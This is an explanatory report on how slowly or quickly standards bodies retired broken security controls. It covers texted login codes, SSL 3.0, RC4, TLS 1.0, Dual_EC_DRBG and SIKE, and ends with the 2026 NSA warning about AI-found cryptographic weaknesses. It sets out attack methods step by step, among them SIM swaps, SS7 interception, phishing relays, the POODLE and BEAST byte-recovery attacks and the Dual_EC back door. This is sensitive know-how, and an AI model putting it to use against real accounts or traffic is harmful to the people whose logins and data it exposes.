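Many websites text customers a short code after they enter a password and require it to log in, so that a thief who has only the password can't get in. By January 2008, South African criminals were defeating these codes by taking over bank customers' phone numbers. NIST proposed to deprecate the codes in May 2016, but 13 months later it dropped the plan and classified them as restricted. It kept that classification in July 2025, and by December 2026 it had set no date for ending their use.

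### How a texted code works

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) give the rules that US federal websites must follow:

1. The user enters a user name and password.
2. The website generates a random code of at least six digits and sends it to a phone number that the user registered earlier.
3. The user reads the code on the phone and types it into the login page.
4. The website checks the code, which works only once and expires after ten minutes.

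Guessing the code is hopeless. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and under NIST's 2017 rules a website had to stop accepting attempts after 100 failures in a row. An attacker who used all 100 would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000. The 2025 edition also prevents an attacker from resetting the count by asking for a new code.

One-time codes sent by text are vulnerable because the phone company delivers them to whichever SIM card is currently linked to the number. A correct code therefore shows that someone could read messages to that number, but not that the person logging in is holding the customer's phone.

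### How attackers get the code

Attackers can intercept texted codes through SS7, the system phone companies use to tell one another where a subscriber's phone is. Engineers designed it in the 1970s for a small group of companies that trusted each other. An attacker with access to SS7 can report that the victim's phone has joined another network, and the victim's texts will then go there. The German researchers Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl demonstrated such attacks at a hacker conference in Hamburg in December 2014. In January 2017, criminals who had already stolen German bank customers' passwords used SS7 to collect the customers' codes and empty their accounts. The phone company O2-Telefónica confirmed the thefts to the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that May.

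In a *SIM swap*, a criminal gets the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, either by posing as the customer or by bribing an employee. A related fraud moves the number to another phone company. A 2013 paper by Mulliner and colleagues, which argued that texted codes were no longer secure, cited a South African news report of such a fraud from January 2008. In November 2012 the trade body for Australian phone companies told banks not to rely on text messages to approve transfers. Lorrie Cranor, chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, lost control of her phones to an impostor in 2016. She reported that monthly complaints about thieves hijacking mobile accounts, or opening them in other people's names, had risen from 1,038 in January 2013 to 2,658 in January 2016.

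An attacker can steal a texted code by relaying a login through a fake page. The victim enters a password on an imitation of the real site, and the attacker immediately enters it on the real one. The real site texts a code to the victim, who types it into the fake page, and the attacker uses it before it expires. The attack does not require any fault in the phone network. Bruce Schneier described it in 2005. In July 2006 the *Washington Post* reported a fake Citibank site that relayed codes from a small electronic device. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented the same method with texted codes in August 2015, in attacks on Iranian activists' email accounts.

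No improvement to the phone network would stop a relay because, as NIST explained in 2017, a code typed by hand is not tied to the session in which the user types it. *Phishing-resistant* methods, such as security keys and passkeys, create that tie by having the user's device sign a message that includes the address of the site it is connected to. A signature made for a fake site therefore does not work on the real one.

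| Method | First public evidence | First known use against real accounts protected by texted codes |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of the number | January 2008, South African press report | The same case |
| Interception | December 2014, Engel and Nohl | January 2017, German bank customers |
| Relay | March 2005, Schneier's description | By August 2015, Iranian activists |

The South African report is the best choice for the first published break because it concerned real losses and showed that a thief could pass the check without the customer's phone. Schneier's essay came earlier, but it was an argument and did not demonstrate an attack on texted codes. NIST first recognised codes sent to a phone in its December 2011 edition so, as with security questions, it approved them after the evidence against them had appeared.

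### The 2016 proposal

NIST began revising its login guidance with a call for comments in April 2015 and published a working draft on 8 May 2016. NIST said in *Announcing Draft Special Publication 800-63-3* (2016) that it had deprecated texted codes and expected to remove them in a future revision. In SecureIDNews' *NIST undertaking ‘significant update’ to digital authentication guidelines* (2016), Paul Grassi, who led the work, called this a "strong signal" to agencies.

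Few people outside the industry noticed the draft until late July, when The Register's *US standards lab says SMS is no good for authentication* (2016) started a run of press coverage. On 26 July, Fortune (2016) quoted the draft as stating that texted codes "will no longer be allowed in future releases of this guidance". By 3 August, the wording had changed to "may no longer be allowed", as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security (2016). NIST was editing the draft publicly on GitHub, so it could change a word without formal notice.

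Between those dates, on 29 July, Grassi published an explanation. The draft contained two separate changes, as NIST set out:

- Agencies would have to check that a number belonged to a mobile phone. Someone can read texts sent to an internet phone number by logging in with a password, so the code might add only a second password to the first.
- Agencies should reconsider texted codes even for real mobile phones, because researchers had shown that intercepting or redirecting messages "en masse" was becoming cheaper and more reliable.

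NIST was most worried about attacks that criminals could carry out remotely against many people. Stealing phones takes time and travel, and the owners soon notice. NIST accepted that a password with a texted code was much safer than a password alone. It proposed deprecating texted codes instead of removing them immediately so that agencies could plan their spending.

### The reversal

NIST collected 266 comments and suggestions during the public preview, which ran until 17 September 2016. In July it had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but according to *Digital Authentication Guideline* (Grassi, 2016), by November it planned a formal comment period from January and a final text in mid-2017. It published the formal draft on 30 January 2017 and the final text on 22 June. NIST received more than 1,400 comments in all, so over 1,100 arrived after the preview.

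CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, objected to NIST's treatment of texted codes in a filing on a different NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework. In *Comments of CTIA*, Sawanobori and Marinho (2017) argued in April that NIST "cannot let the perfect be the enemy of the good". They wanted the agency to avoid favouring particular technologies, and said it would be a major success if people adopted two-step login of any kind. In a survey they cited, 28% of respondents never used two-step login.

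In the final text, NIST removed the word "deprecated". It wrote that use of the phone network for login codes "is RESTRICTED" and that it might adjust this status as threats and the network changed. In May 2016 NIST had expected to remove texted codes, but the new wording left it free to relax the conditions, tighten them or keep them unchanged.

NIST's *Mic Drop*, which announced the final text, was unclear about the change. It listed "plain old SMS" among the practices that were gone, then added that texts were still allowable with some security measures. It gave no reason for dropping the deprecation. On a company blog, an employee of SAP, a software firm that then sold text-messaging services, noted that CTIA and others had lobbied against the draft and concluded that "something must have worked". The timing is consistent with that, but the post offers no evidence from inside NIST. The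 agency also had a practical reason for caution, since many people had no other second step available.

NIST proposed deprecating text-message codes when mass interception had been shown only in the laboratory. It withdrew the proposal when it published its final guidance, seven weeks after O2-Telefónica confirmed the German thefts, the first confirmed case.

### What "restricted" requires

An organisation that uses texted codes must assess the risk and formally accept it. NIST then gives the operator four duties:

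- Offer every user at least one alternative that is not restricted and is strong enough for the same service.
- Tell users about the security risks of texted codes and about the alternatives.
- Include the added risk to users in its risk assessment.
- Write a plan for moving away from texted codes in case NIST stops allowing them.

The operator should also look for warning signs before sending a code, such as a recent SIM card change. If it decides the risk to anyone is unacceptable, it must stop using the codes. Texted codes have never qualified for the highest of NIST's three login levels, which requires resistance to fake login pages.

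NIST (2022) said that it had borrowed the term "restricted" from its cryptography team. In Barker and Roginsky's 2011 schedule for retiring encryption methods, a restricted algorithm was a deprecated one with extra conditions attached. When NIST applied the term to texted codes, it kept the conditions without deprecating the codes.

The status is therefore a weak way to end the use of a control. Users who choose texted codes because they are familiar can keep choosing them after reading the notice, and an agency can satisfy the rule with a migration plan that has no date. The requirement to offer an alternative is more effective because it forces agencies to build the replacement before they need it.

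### The 2025 edition

In the 2017 announcement, NIST wrote that it did not want to wait until needs had shifted and then spend more than a year on a revision. The next edition took eight years, although it published answers to common questions and a supplement in between.

NIST opened the revision in June 2020 by asking, among other things, whether texted codes should keep their restricted status. In CTIA's August response, *Comments of CTIA*, Sawanobori, Marinho and Tiano (2020) argued that agencies should choose a method according to the sensitivity of the data, and that texts were convenient and available almost everywhere. They warned that if login became too burdensome, users would avoid it or find insecure shortcuts. They also asked NIST to keep the guidance aimed at federal agencies, although CTIA's members have a commercial interest in how private companies use it.

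| | 2017 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| First call for comments | April 2015 | June 2020 |
| Drafts for comment | May 2016 (preview), January 2017 | December 2022, August 2024 |
| Final text | 22 June 2017 | July 2025 |
| Call to final text | 2 years 2 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Comments received | More than 1,400 | Nearly 6,000 |
| Status of texted codes | Restricted | Restricted |

The first draft of the new edition drew nearly 4,000 comments and the second about 2,000, according to NIST's slides, *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4* (2025). The slides give the first comment period as 180 days, but the draft itself, *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2022), gives it as 16 December 2022 to 14 April 2023, which is 119 days including a three-week extension. NIST describes the whole process as lasting almost four years, which leaves out the first year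 after the call.

After these revisions, codes sent by text or read out in a phone call were the only restricted method in the guidance. NIST described them as less secure but still "necessary for some government-to-public applications", its clearest stated reason for keeping them. It removed the ban on internet phone numbers, the subject of half of Grassi's explanation in 2016. But agencies must now offer the public a phishing-resistant option wherever they require two-step login, and must require their own staff to use one.

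NIST treated another method more severely in the same edition, banning it outright. Some apps showed a number on both the login page and the phone, and asked the user to confirm that the two matched. Attackers sent repeated requests until a tired user approved one without looking. App makers could fix this with a software update that asks the user to type the number, but there is no equivalent fix for texted codes.

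Both editions treated email codes more strictly than texted ones, although outsiders can sometimes read either. The difference is that a user can often open an email account with only a password, whereas a text normally reaches one SIM card.

### The case for keeping texted codes

The best evidence in favour of text-message codes comes from 2019, when Google and researchers at New York University and the University of California, San Diego, examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google asked for further proof of identity when a login looked suspicious, and the researchers compared how often each type of proof stopped the attacker.

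| Proof requested | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code texted to a registered number | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Approval on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most account theft is automated. Criminals take passwords leaked from one site and try them on many others, and a texted code stops them because they have no access to the phone. Personal knowledge questions stopped as few as 10% of phishing attempts in one study. A texted code was a large improvement for people who would otherwise have had only a password.

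Google's figures cover only codes requested for logins that its own detection systems flagged as suspicious. A criminal who expected the check could have prepared for it. The study also predates the spread of cheap relay services, and attackers running what Google counted as "bulk" phishing in 2019 usually could not collect a code and use it within minutes.

Losses to SIM swapping are small relative to the number of people who receive codes by text. The FBI received 1,611 complaints in 2021, with losses of $68 million, and 982 in 2024, with losses of about $26 million. These figures cover only reported cases, but they support CTIA's view that a code sent by text is adequate for many low-value accounts.

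### The case against

Comparing texted codes with a password alone was right in 2016, when many users had no convenient alternative. Most newer phones and computers now support passkeys, so it increasingly makes sense to compare texted codes with methods that resist phishing.

An attack in the summer of 2022 came close to a controlled comparison of one-time codes and security keys. The same group, or one using very similar methods, sent text messages to employees of two American internet companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, with links to fake login pages that collected passwords and one-time codes. The attackers got into Twilio's systems. At Cloudflare, three employees entered their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because the company required security keys. The security firm Group-IB found that the wider campaign affected more than 130 organisations. The attack is evidence against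 relying on any code that a user types, including codes from an app.

By then criminals could also rent relay services and carry out the attack with little skill. Interception, the danger NIST stressed in 2016, has turned out to be less common than relay attacks for ordinary users, but it matters far more to people a government wants to watch.

In 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into several American phone companies, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. Text messages are not encrypted from end to end, so an intruder inside a phone company can read them without exploiting SS7 or deceiving the customer. On 18 December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance telling senior officials and politicians, "Do not use SMS as a second factor for authentication." The advice was not binding and did not cover the general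 public. NIST published its new edition seven months later and left the restricted status unchanged.

### Regulators that set end dates

Bank regulators had an easier task than NIST, because most bank customers already had their bank's app. Singapore acted after a fraud in December 2021, in which about 790 customers of the bank OCBC entered their details and codes on fake websites and lost S$13.7 million. On 9 July 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the banks' association announced that the major retail banks would phase out one-time codes for logins within three months for customers who had set up a digital token, a feature of the bank's app that confirms a login. Other customers could still receive codes.

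The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates went further, instructing banks to start replacing codes sent by text and email in July 2025, for payments as well as logins, and to finish by March 2026. The usual substitute is approval in the bank's app.

App approval leaves no code for a fake page to collect, and a SIM swap no longer helps the thief. However, it is not always phishing-resistant, because a customer who believes a fake site is real may approve the thief's login in the app. The same weakness led NIST to ban the matching of numbers.

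Other regulators have kept texted codes. The European Banking Authority accepted them in 2019 as proof that a customer has a particular SIM card. India's central bank encouraged alternatives in rules that took effect in April 2026 but did not ban texted codes.

In January 2022, the US Office of Management and Budget ordered federal agencies to stop using login methods that cannot resist phishing, including texted codes, by the end of September 2024, but only for staff and contractors. Agencies know their employees and can issue them smart cards or security keys, but they cannot order members of the public to obtain either, and refusing texted codes may shut some people out of benefits.

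| Milestone | Date | After the first published break (January 2008) | After interception was demonstrated (December 2014) | Document that fixes the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation proposed | 8 May 2016 | 8 years 4 months | 1 year 5 months | NIST, draft announcement |
| Restricted instead | 22 June 2017 | 9 years 5 months | 2 years 6 months | Grassi, document history |
| Deadline for federal staff to stop | 30 September 2024 | 16 years 8 months | 9 years 9 months | Office of Management and Budget, January 2022 memorandum |
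| Officials at high risk advised to stop | 18 December 2024 | 16 years 11 months | 10 years | CISA guidance |
| Restricted status kept | July 2025 | 17 years 6 months | 10 years 7 months | NIST, 2025 edition |

NIST has never formally deprecated codes sent by text message, so their revision lag is still growing. By December 2026, 18 years and 11 months had passed since the first published break. Agencies usually have a year to comply with a new edition of NIST's guidance, and for the 2025 edition that year ended in the summer of 2026. A federal website that requires two-step login should now offer a phishing-resistant option, but it may still offer texted codes as well.

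## Cases in which officials responded within days or months

Officials have responded within days or months in a few cases, although NIST still permits text-message codes almost 19 years after the first published break. The IETF banned SSL 3.0, an early method of encrypting web traffic, eight months after researchers broke it. NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator, within a week of press reports that linked it to the NSA. In December 2026, NIST promised a faster schedule for retiring today's encryption one day after the NSA issued a warning. Removing broken methods from working systems has taken much longer.

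### SSL 3.0

Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, published SSL 3.0 in 1996. The IETF replaced it with TLS 1.0 in 1999, but browsers kept SSL 3.0 as a fallback and retried failed connections with older versions. An attacker on the same network could therefore force a browser to use SSL 3.0 by blocking the newer versions.

On 14 October 2014 three Google engineers, Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz, published an attack called POODLE that used this fallback. In CBC mode, which Sweet32 later exploited too, SSL 3.0 encrypts a message as a chain of fixed-length blocks and fills any gap in the last block with padding. The last padding byte gives the number of padding bytes before it, and the receiver does not check those earlier bytes.

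The attack recovers a secret login cookie one byte at a time:

1. A script on a web page that the victim visits makes the browser send requests to the target site. The attacker adjusts their length so that the last block is all padding and the wanted byte sits at the end of an earlier block, C_i.
2. The attacker replaces the last encrypted block, C_n, with a copy of C_i.
3. The server decrypts the copy and combines it with the block before it. It accepts the message only if the final byte comes out as L − 1, where L is the block length in bytes. This happens about once in 256 attempts.
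4. After a success, the attacker can calculate the byte from values that any eavesdropper can see:

last byte of P_i = (L − 1) ⊕ last byte of C_{i−1} ⊕ last byte of C_{n−1}

At 256 requests per byte, a 16-character cookie takes about 4,100 requests.

Mozilla announced on 14 October 2014, the day the POODLE attack on SSL 3.0 was disclosed, that it would switch off the protocol in Firefox 34, which it released on 1 December. Google removed it from Chrome in January 2015. The change affected few people, because Firefox used SSL 3.0 for only about 0.3% of its encrypted connections. The IETF banned the protocol in June 2015 with RFC 7568.

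Shops and payment companies needed longer to stop using the older protocols. In April 2015 the card industry's security council ruled that SSL and early versions of TLS no longer counted as strong encryption, and gave companies until 30 June 2016 to stop using them. In December 2015 it moved the deadline to 30 June 2018, three years and eight months after the POODLE attack was disclosed.

### RC4 in web encryption

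RC4, the cipher in WEP, also protected much of the web. Its keystream is not perfectly random. In 2001 Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that the second byte is zero about once in 128 times, twice as often as it should be. Whenever that happens, the encrypted byte is the same as the original:

C₂ = P₂ ⊕ 0 = P₂

If a browser sends the same message over many connections, each with a new key, the most common value of C₂ will be P₂.

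In March 2013 a group that included Kenneth Paterson and Daniel J. Bernstein announced that they had found similar patterns throughout the first 256 bytes. They could use these patterns to recover a secret that a browser sends repeatedly, such as a login cookie, with about 2^26 (67 million) connections.

About half of encrypted web traffic used RC4 at the time, partly because many security experts had advised websites to switch to it after the BEAST attack. Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo had demonstrated in 2011 that BEAST worked against the CBC mode in TLS 1.0. The best alternative to both RC4 and CBC was a newer way of using AES, but it required TLS 1.2, which few browsers supported in early 2013.

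Microsoft advised its customers to turn RC4 off in November 2013. The IETF prohibited it in TLS in February 2015, 23 months after the attack, reasoning that such attacks were close to practical. In July 2015, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens recovered an RC4-encrypted cookie in 75 hours. Google and Mozilla removed RC4 from their browsers in January 2016.

### TLS 1.0 and 1.1

The IETF took far longer to deprecate TLS 1.0, although BEAST had exposed a fault in it. TLS 1.0 uses the last encrypted block of one message, C_last, as the starting block for the next, so an eavesdropper knows the starting block in advance. To test whether a secret block P_i equals a guess G, the attacker makes the browser send

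X = G ⊕ C_{i−1} ⊕ C_last

The browser XORs X with C_last before encrypting it, which leaves G ⊕ C_{i−1}. If the guess is right, this encrypts to C_i. The attacker shifts the secret along so that only one byte of the block is unknown, and so needs at most 256 guesses for each byte.

TLS 1.1, which the IETF published in 2006, had already fixed the predictable starting blocks that BEAST exploited in TLS 1.0. The IETF deprecated TLS 1.0 in March 2021, nine years and six months after BEAST. Deprecation had become much less urgent because browser makers sent the first byte of each message separately, which made the next starting block unpredictable. The IETF deprecated TLS 1.1 at the same time, although it had never suffered a comparable attack, mainly because it relied on MD5 and SHA-1 and could not use newer ciphers.

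Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced in October 2018 that they would stop supporting TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in March 2020. At the time of the announcement, only 0.5% of Chrome's encrypted connections used them. Mozilla removed them from Firefox on schedule but soon restored them so that people could reach government websites with Covid-19 information. It removed them again that summer.

The old TLS versions were about as rare in 2018 as SSL 3.0 had been in 2014. In both cases, browser makers committed to dropping support before the IETF issued its formal ban. Much of the difference between eight months and nine and a half years is the time people took to stop using TLS 1.0.

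### Dual_EC_DRBG

Software uses a random number generator to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict its output can work out the keys. In June 2006 NIST approved four generators in a Special Publication. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was based on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result should be infeasible.

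The standard fixed two points on the curve, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s, which changes at each step. In simplified form:

r_i = x(s_i Q)
s_{i+1} = x(s_i P)

Here x is the first coordinate of a point. The generator removes 16 bits from r_i, outputs the rest, and keeps s_{i+1} for the next step.

Suppose someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. They can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover the point s_i Q. Multiplying it by e gives

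e(s_i Q) = s_i(eQ) = s_i P

The first coordinate of that point is the next secret number, so from then on they can predict everything the generator produces. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, described this at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not say that anyone had such a number. But the NSA had supplied the two points, and nobody had explained how it chose them.

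NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG when it revised the publication in January 2012. Most developers avoided the generator because it was much slower than the other three, but RSA Security had made it the default in one of its encryption libraries.

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. The *Times* wrote that one of these was a 2006 standard in which two Microsoft cryptographers had found a flaw. Within a week NIST strongly recommended that people stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator in that standard, and reopened the standard for comment. It removed the generator from a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final version in June 2015.

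NIST's warning came soon after the press reports, but six years and one month after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. NIST could easily have given the same advice in 2007, because the publication that specified the generator also offered three alternatives. Officials may have hesitated because the talk showed only that a back door was possible. But that possibility was reason enough to avoid a random number generator, because users had no way to rule it out.

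Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, was still shipping the Dual_EC_DRBG generator in its firewalls more than two years after NIST's warning. In December 2015 the company disclosed that someone had inserted unauthorised code into the firewalls' software. Outside researchers found that the intruder had replaced the Q point in Juniper's version of the generator in 2012, which would have let anyone who knew the matching number decrypt customers' traffic.

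The affair also damaged trust in NIST, which then reviewed how it develops cryptographic standards. That review led to the 2016 process document, which has rules on publishing comments and explaining changes.

### SIKE and HAWK

A standards body has the least work to do when an algorithm fails before it becomes a standard. NIST chooses its post-quantum algorithms through public competitions in which outside cryptographers try to break the candidates. On 5 July 2022 it announced its first choices and kept four other candidates for further study, including SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key.

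On 5 July 2022 NIST kept four key-exchange algorithms, including SIKE, under consideration for standardization. Twenty-five days later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core. In SIKE, each side sends an elliptic curve together with the positions of certain points. Castryck and Decru used those extra points and a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the secret. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure, and NIST stopped considering it. In March 2025 NIST selected another of the four, HQC.

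SIKE's failure came closer to causing harm than the dates suggest. Its underlying method had survived 11 years of public study before an attack published in one paper broke it. Cloudflare and Google had tested SIKE on real web connections in 2019, but they combined it with an established elliptic-curve method, so its failure did not expose that traffic.

On 21 May 2026, NIST advanced the signature scheme HAWK to the third round of another competition. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small test version much weaker than the versions meant for real use. According to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, the round should last about two years, and all nine teams can submit changes to their designs. HAWK's designers can respond to the attack during this round, and NIST can still reject the scheme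 in 2028 without recalling it from any product.

### The weaknesses that AI companies reported privately

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. On 2 December the NSA warned about separate, unpublished discoveries, and many people confused the two sets of findings.

The lattice papers do not break anything in use. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that one paper describes a new attack for quantum computers and that the other three support the security of lattice methods. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers, studied the results before publication and found no new attack for ordinary computers. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, the quantum attack would need far more than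 2^1000 operations, compared with 2^128 to try every AES-128 key. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but considers it an open question whether they could ever make it work.

The NSA's warning was based on different findings. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies wrote that these weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public.

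VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gave a slightly different account, reporting that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The two accounts are compatible. Wang, Yin and Yu also had a mathematical weakness and an estimate of the computation needed when they attacked SHA-1 in 2005, and 12 years passed before anyone produced a collision.

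### Which algorithms are affected

Officials have not named the affected algorithms. The best clue is that the NSA, in its guidance, has asked operators of classified and military networks to look for encryption that is not on its approved lists. According to *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), the examples include elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. This covers the 256-bit curves that most websites use. Garrett, a security developer, cautioned that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each type, so omitting an algorithm does not mean the agency considers it insecure.

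Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, went further in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, but that RSA encryption and the larger P-384 curve might still serve as a stopgap. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected other statements. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

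Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" in a narrower sense than most people do. The best published general attack on a 256-bit curve needs about

√(π × 2^256 / 4) ≈ 0.89 × 2^128

steps. As with SHA-1, any method that needs substantially fewer counts as a break. An attack that took 2^100 steps would be about 240 million times faster than the published one. But 2^100 is still about a million times the 2^80 computations that would have cost $4 billion for SHA-1 at 2020 prices. Without the real number, outsiders cannot tell whether the weakness is an emergency.

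Google has decided that from March 2027 Chrome will reject certification authorities that use P-256 keys, which is consistent with Valsorda's reading but does not prove it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery affects cryptography in current use. They too saw no immediate threat.

### The old deadlines and the new ones

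NIST published its first timetable for retiring RSA and elliptic curves as a draft in November 2024. The draft deprecated only the weaker key sizes after 2030 and disallowed all key sizes after 2035. P-256 was not among the weaker sizes, so agencies could have used it without restriction until 2035.

Some cryptographers found this too slow. Bernstein (2024), who had also worked on the RC4 attack, wrote in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* that he had hoped for a much faster end to elliptic curves used alone. He also wanted NIST to make clear that it would still permit them in combination with a post-quantum method. Such a *hybrid* connection stays safe as long as either method remains unbroken.

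NIST (2026) announced the final version of NIST IR 8547 on 27 October 2026, almost two years after the draft. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the report deprecated RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 and confirmed that manufacturers could get hybrid key exchange validated. It kept 2035 as the final date. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the report also set milestones for 2030 and 2031, the same years as in Executive Order 14412 of June 2026.

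NIST responded to the NSA's warning on 3 December, 37 days after the final report, writing that it and other cryptographers needed to re-evaluate their projections. Soghoian reported that NIST was assessing whether current standards were still adequate and would soon publish a more aggressive timeline for deprecation. NIST named no algorithm and gave no date. The new timeline would appear in November 2028 if it took as long as the old one, but NIST evidently intends to publish it sooner.

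Several organisations have set dates without waiting for it.

| Organisation | Requirement or plan | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | New equipment for classified and military systems must generally support its post-quantum list, CNSA 2.0 | 1 January 2027 | Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* |
| Google | Chrome rejects certification authorities that use P-256 keys | 15 March 2027 | Google |
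| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems to post-quantum methods | First half of 2027 | Anthropic |
| Google | Recommended date for finishing migration, set in March 2026 | 2029 | Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* |
| US government | Most important systems use post-quantum key exchange | 2030 | Matishak and Martin |
| US government | Most important systems use post-quantum signatures | 2031 | Matishak and Martin |
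| NIST | RSA and elliptic curves disallowed, unless the new timeline changes this | After 2035 | EconoTimes |

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years later, and they expect to move their critical systems before the rest.

### The dispute over secrecy

The AI companies and the government had been discussing the findings since the summer, according to VandeHei. If those discussions began between June and August, officials knew of a possible problem for three to six months before they warned the public. The companies will not publish exact dates, so outsiders cannot calculate how quickly officials responded.

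VandeHei reported that the companies had told both the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, about the findings. On 27 October, NIST nonetheless published a timetable that ran to 2035. It is not publicly known whether the cryptographers responsible for the timetable knew about the findings.

According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused AI-assisted cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users could do with AI models and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding.

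Supporters of secrecy argue that a published method would help attackers before most organisations had replaced their encryption. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees the results. VandeHei thought the arrangement was smart and noted that the NSA had issued its warning sooner than the companies expected.

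Soghoian, an independent security expert, argues that the policy will fail because foreign companies can do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a similar point by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, secrecy provides only a few months for a migration that will take years.

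Soghoian also worries that fear will push organisations into rushed upgrades that take important systems offline. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and he wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for it publicly. Dual_EC_DRBG is a good reason for this, because the NSA supplied the suspect points in that standard and is now asking the public to act on evidence it will not show. The NSA's advice to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards is easier to trust because outside cryptographers have spent years testing them.

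When Google and CWI announced the first SHA-1 collision in 2017, they named the function and published the two files, but waited 90 days before releasing the code. Officials could similarly name the affected algorithms and withhold the method. An organisation that cannot adopt post-quantum encryption this year would then know whether moving from P-256 to P-384 or RSA was worthwhile. The risk is that naming the algorithms would also show rival AI laboratories where to look. But the NSA's list and Google's deadline have already pointed many people towards P-256, so keeping the names secret now offers much less protection.

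### Quick warnings and slow replacement

Officials can issue a warning quickly because it needs no comment period and has no legal force. Replacing a control takes longer, even in the fastest cases, because it depends on everyone who uses it.

| Control | Start | End | Interval | Document that fixes the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 3.0 | POODLE, 14 October 2014 | Prohibited, June 2015 | 8 months | IETF, RFC 7568 |
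| SSL 3.0 | Same | Last day for card data, 30 June 2018 | 3 years 8 months | Card industry council, December 2015 announcement |
| RC4 in TLS | Cookie recovery, March 2013 | Prohibited, February 2015 | 1 year 11 months | IETF, RFC 7465 |
| TLS 1.0 | BEAST, September 2011 | Deprecated, March 2021 | 9 years 6 months | IETF, RFC 8996 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Shumow and Ferguson, August 2007 | Official warning, September 2013 | 6 years 1 month | NIST, September 2013 bulletin |
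| Dual_EC_DRBG | Press reports, 5 September 2013 | Official warning, September 2013 | Less than a week | NIST, September 2013 bulletin |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Same | Removed, June 2015 | 1 year 9 months | NIST, revised Special Publication |
| RSA and elliptic curves | NSA warning, 2 December 2026 | Faster timeline promised, 3 December 2026 | 1 day | NIST |
| RSA and elliptic curves | Same | Last permitted day under the current timeline, 31 December 2035 | 9 years 1 month | Moody and colleagues |

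The post-quantum migration is going fastest where a few companies control the software at both ends of a connection. Martin reported that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network, a little over two years after NIST standardised it. Most of those connections also use an older method, so they would stay secure if either one failed. Browser makers could add ML-KEM through ordinary updates, without users having to do anything.

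Signatures are harder to replace because a device must be able to check them for as long as it is in use. NSA (2026) singled out *firmware*, the software built into a device, and the chips that check it when the device starts. Manufacturers may be unable to update the algorithms in those chips after sale. The agency told buyers to ask for post-quantum signatures in new equipment now and to plan to replace hardware that cannot support them.

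## What made revision fast or slow

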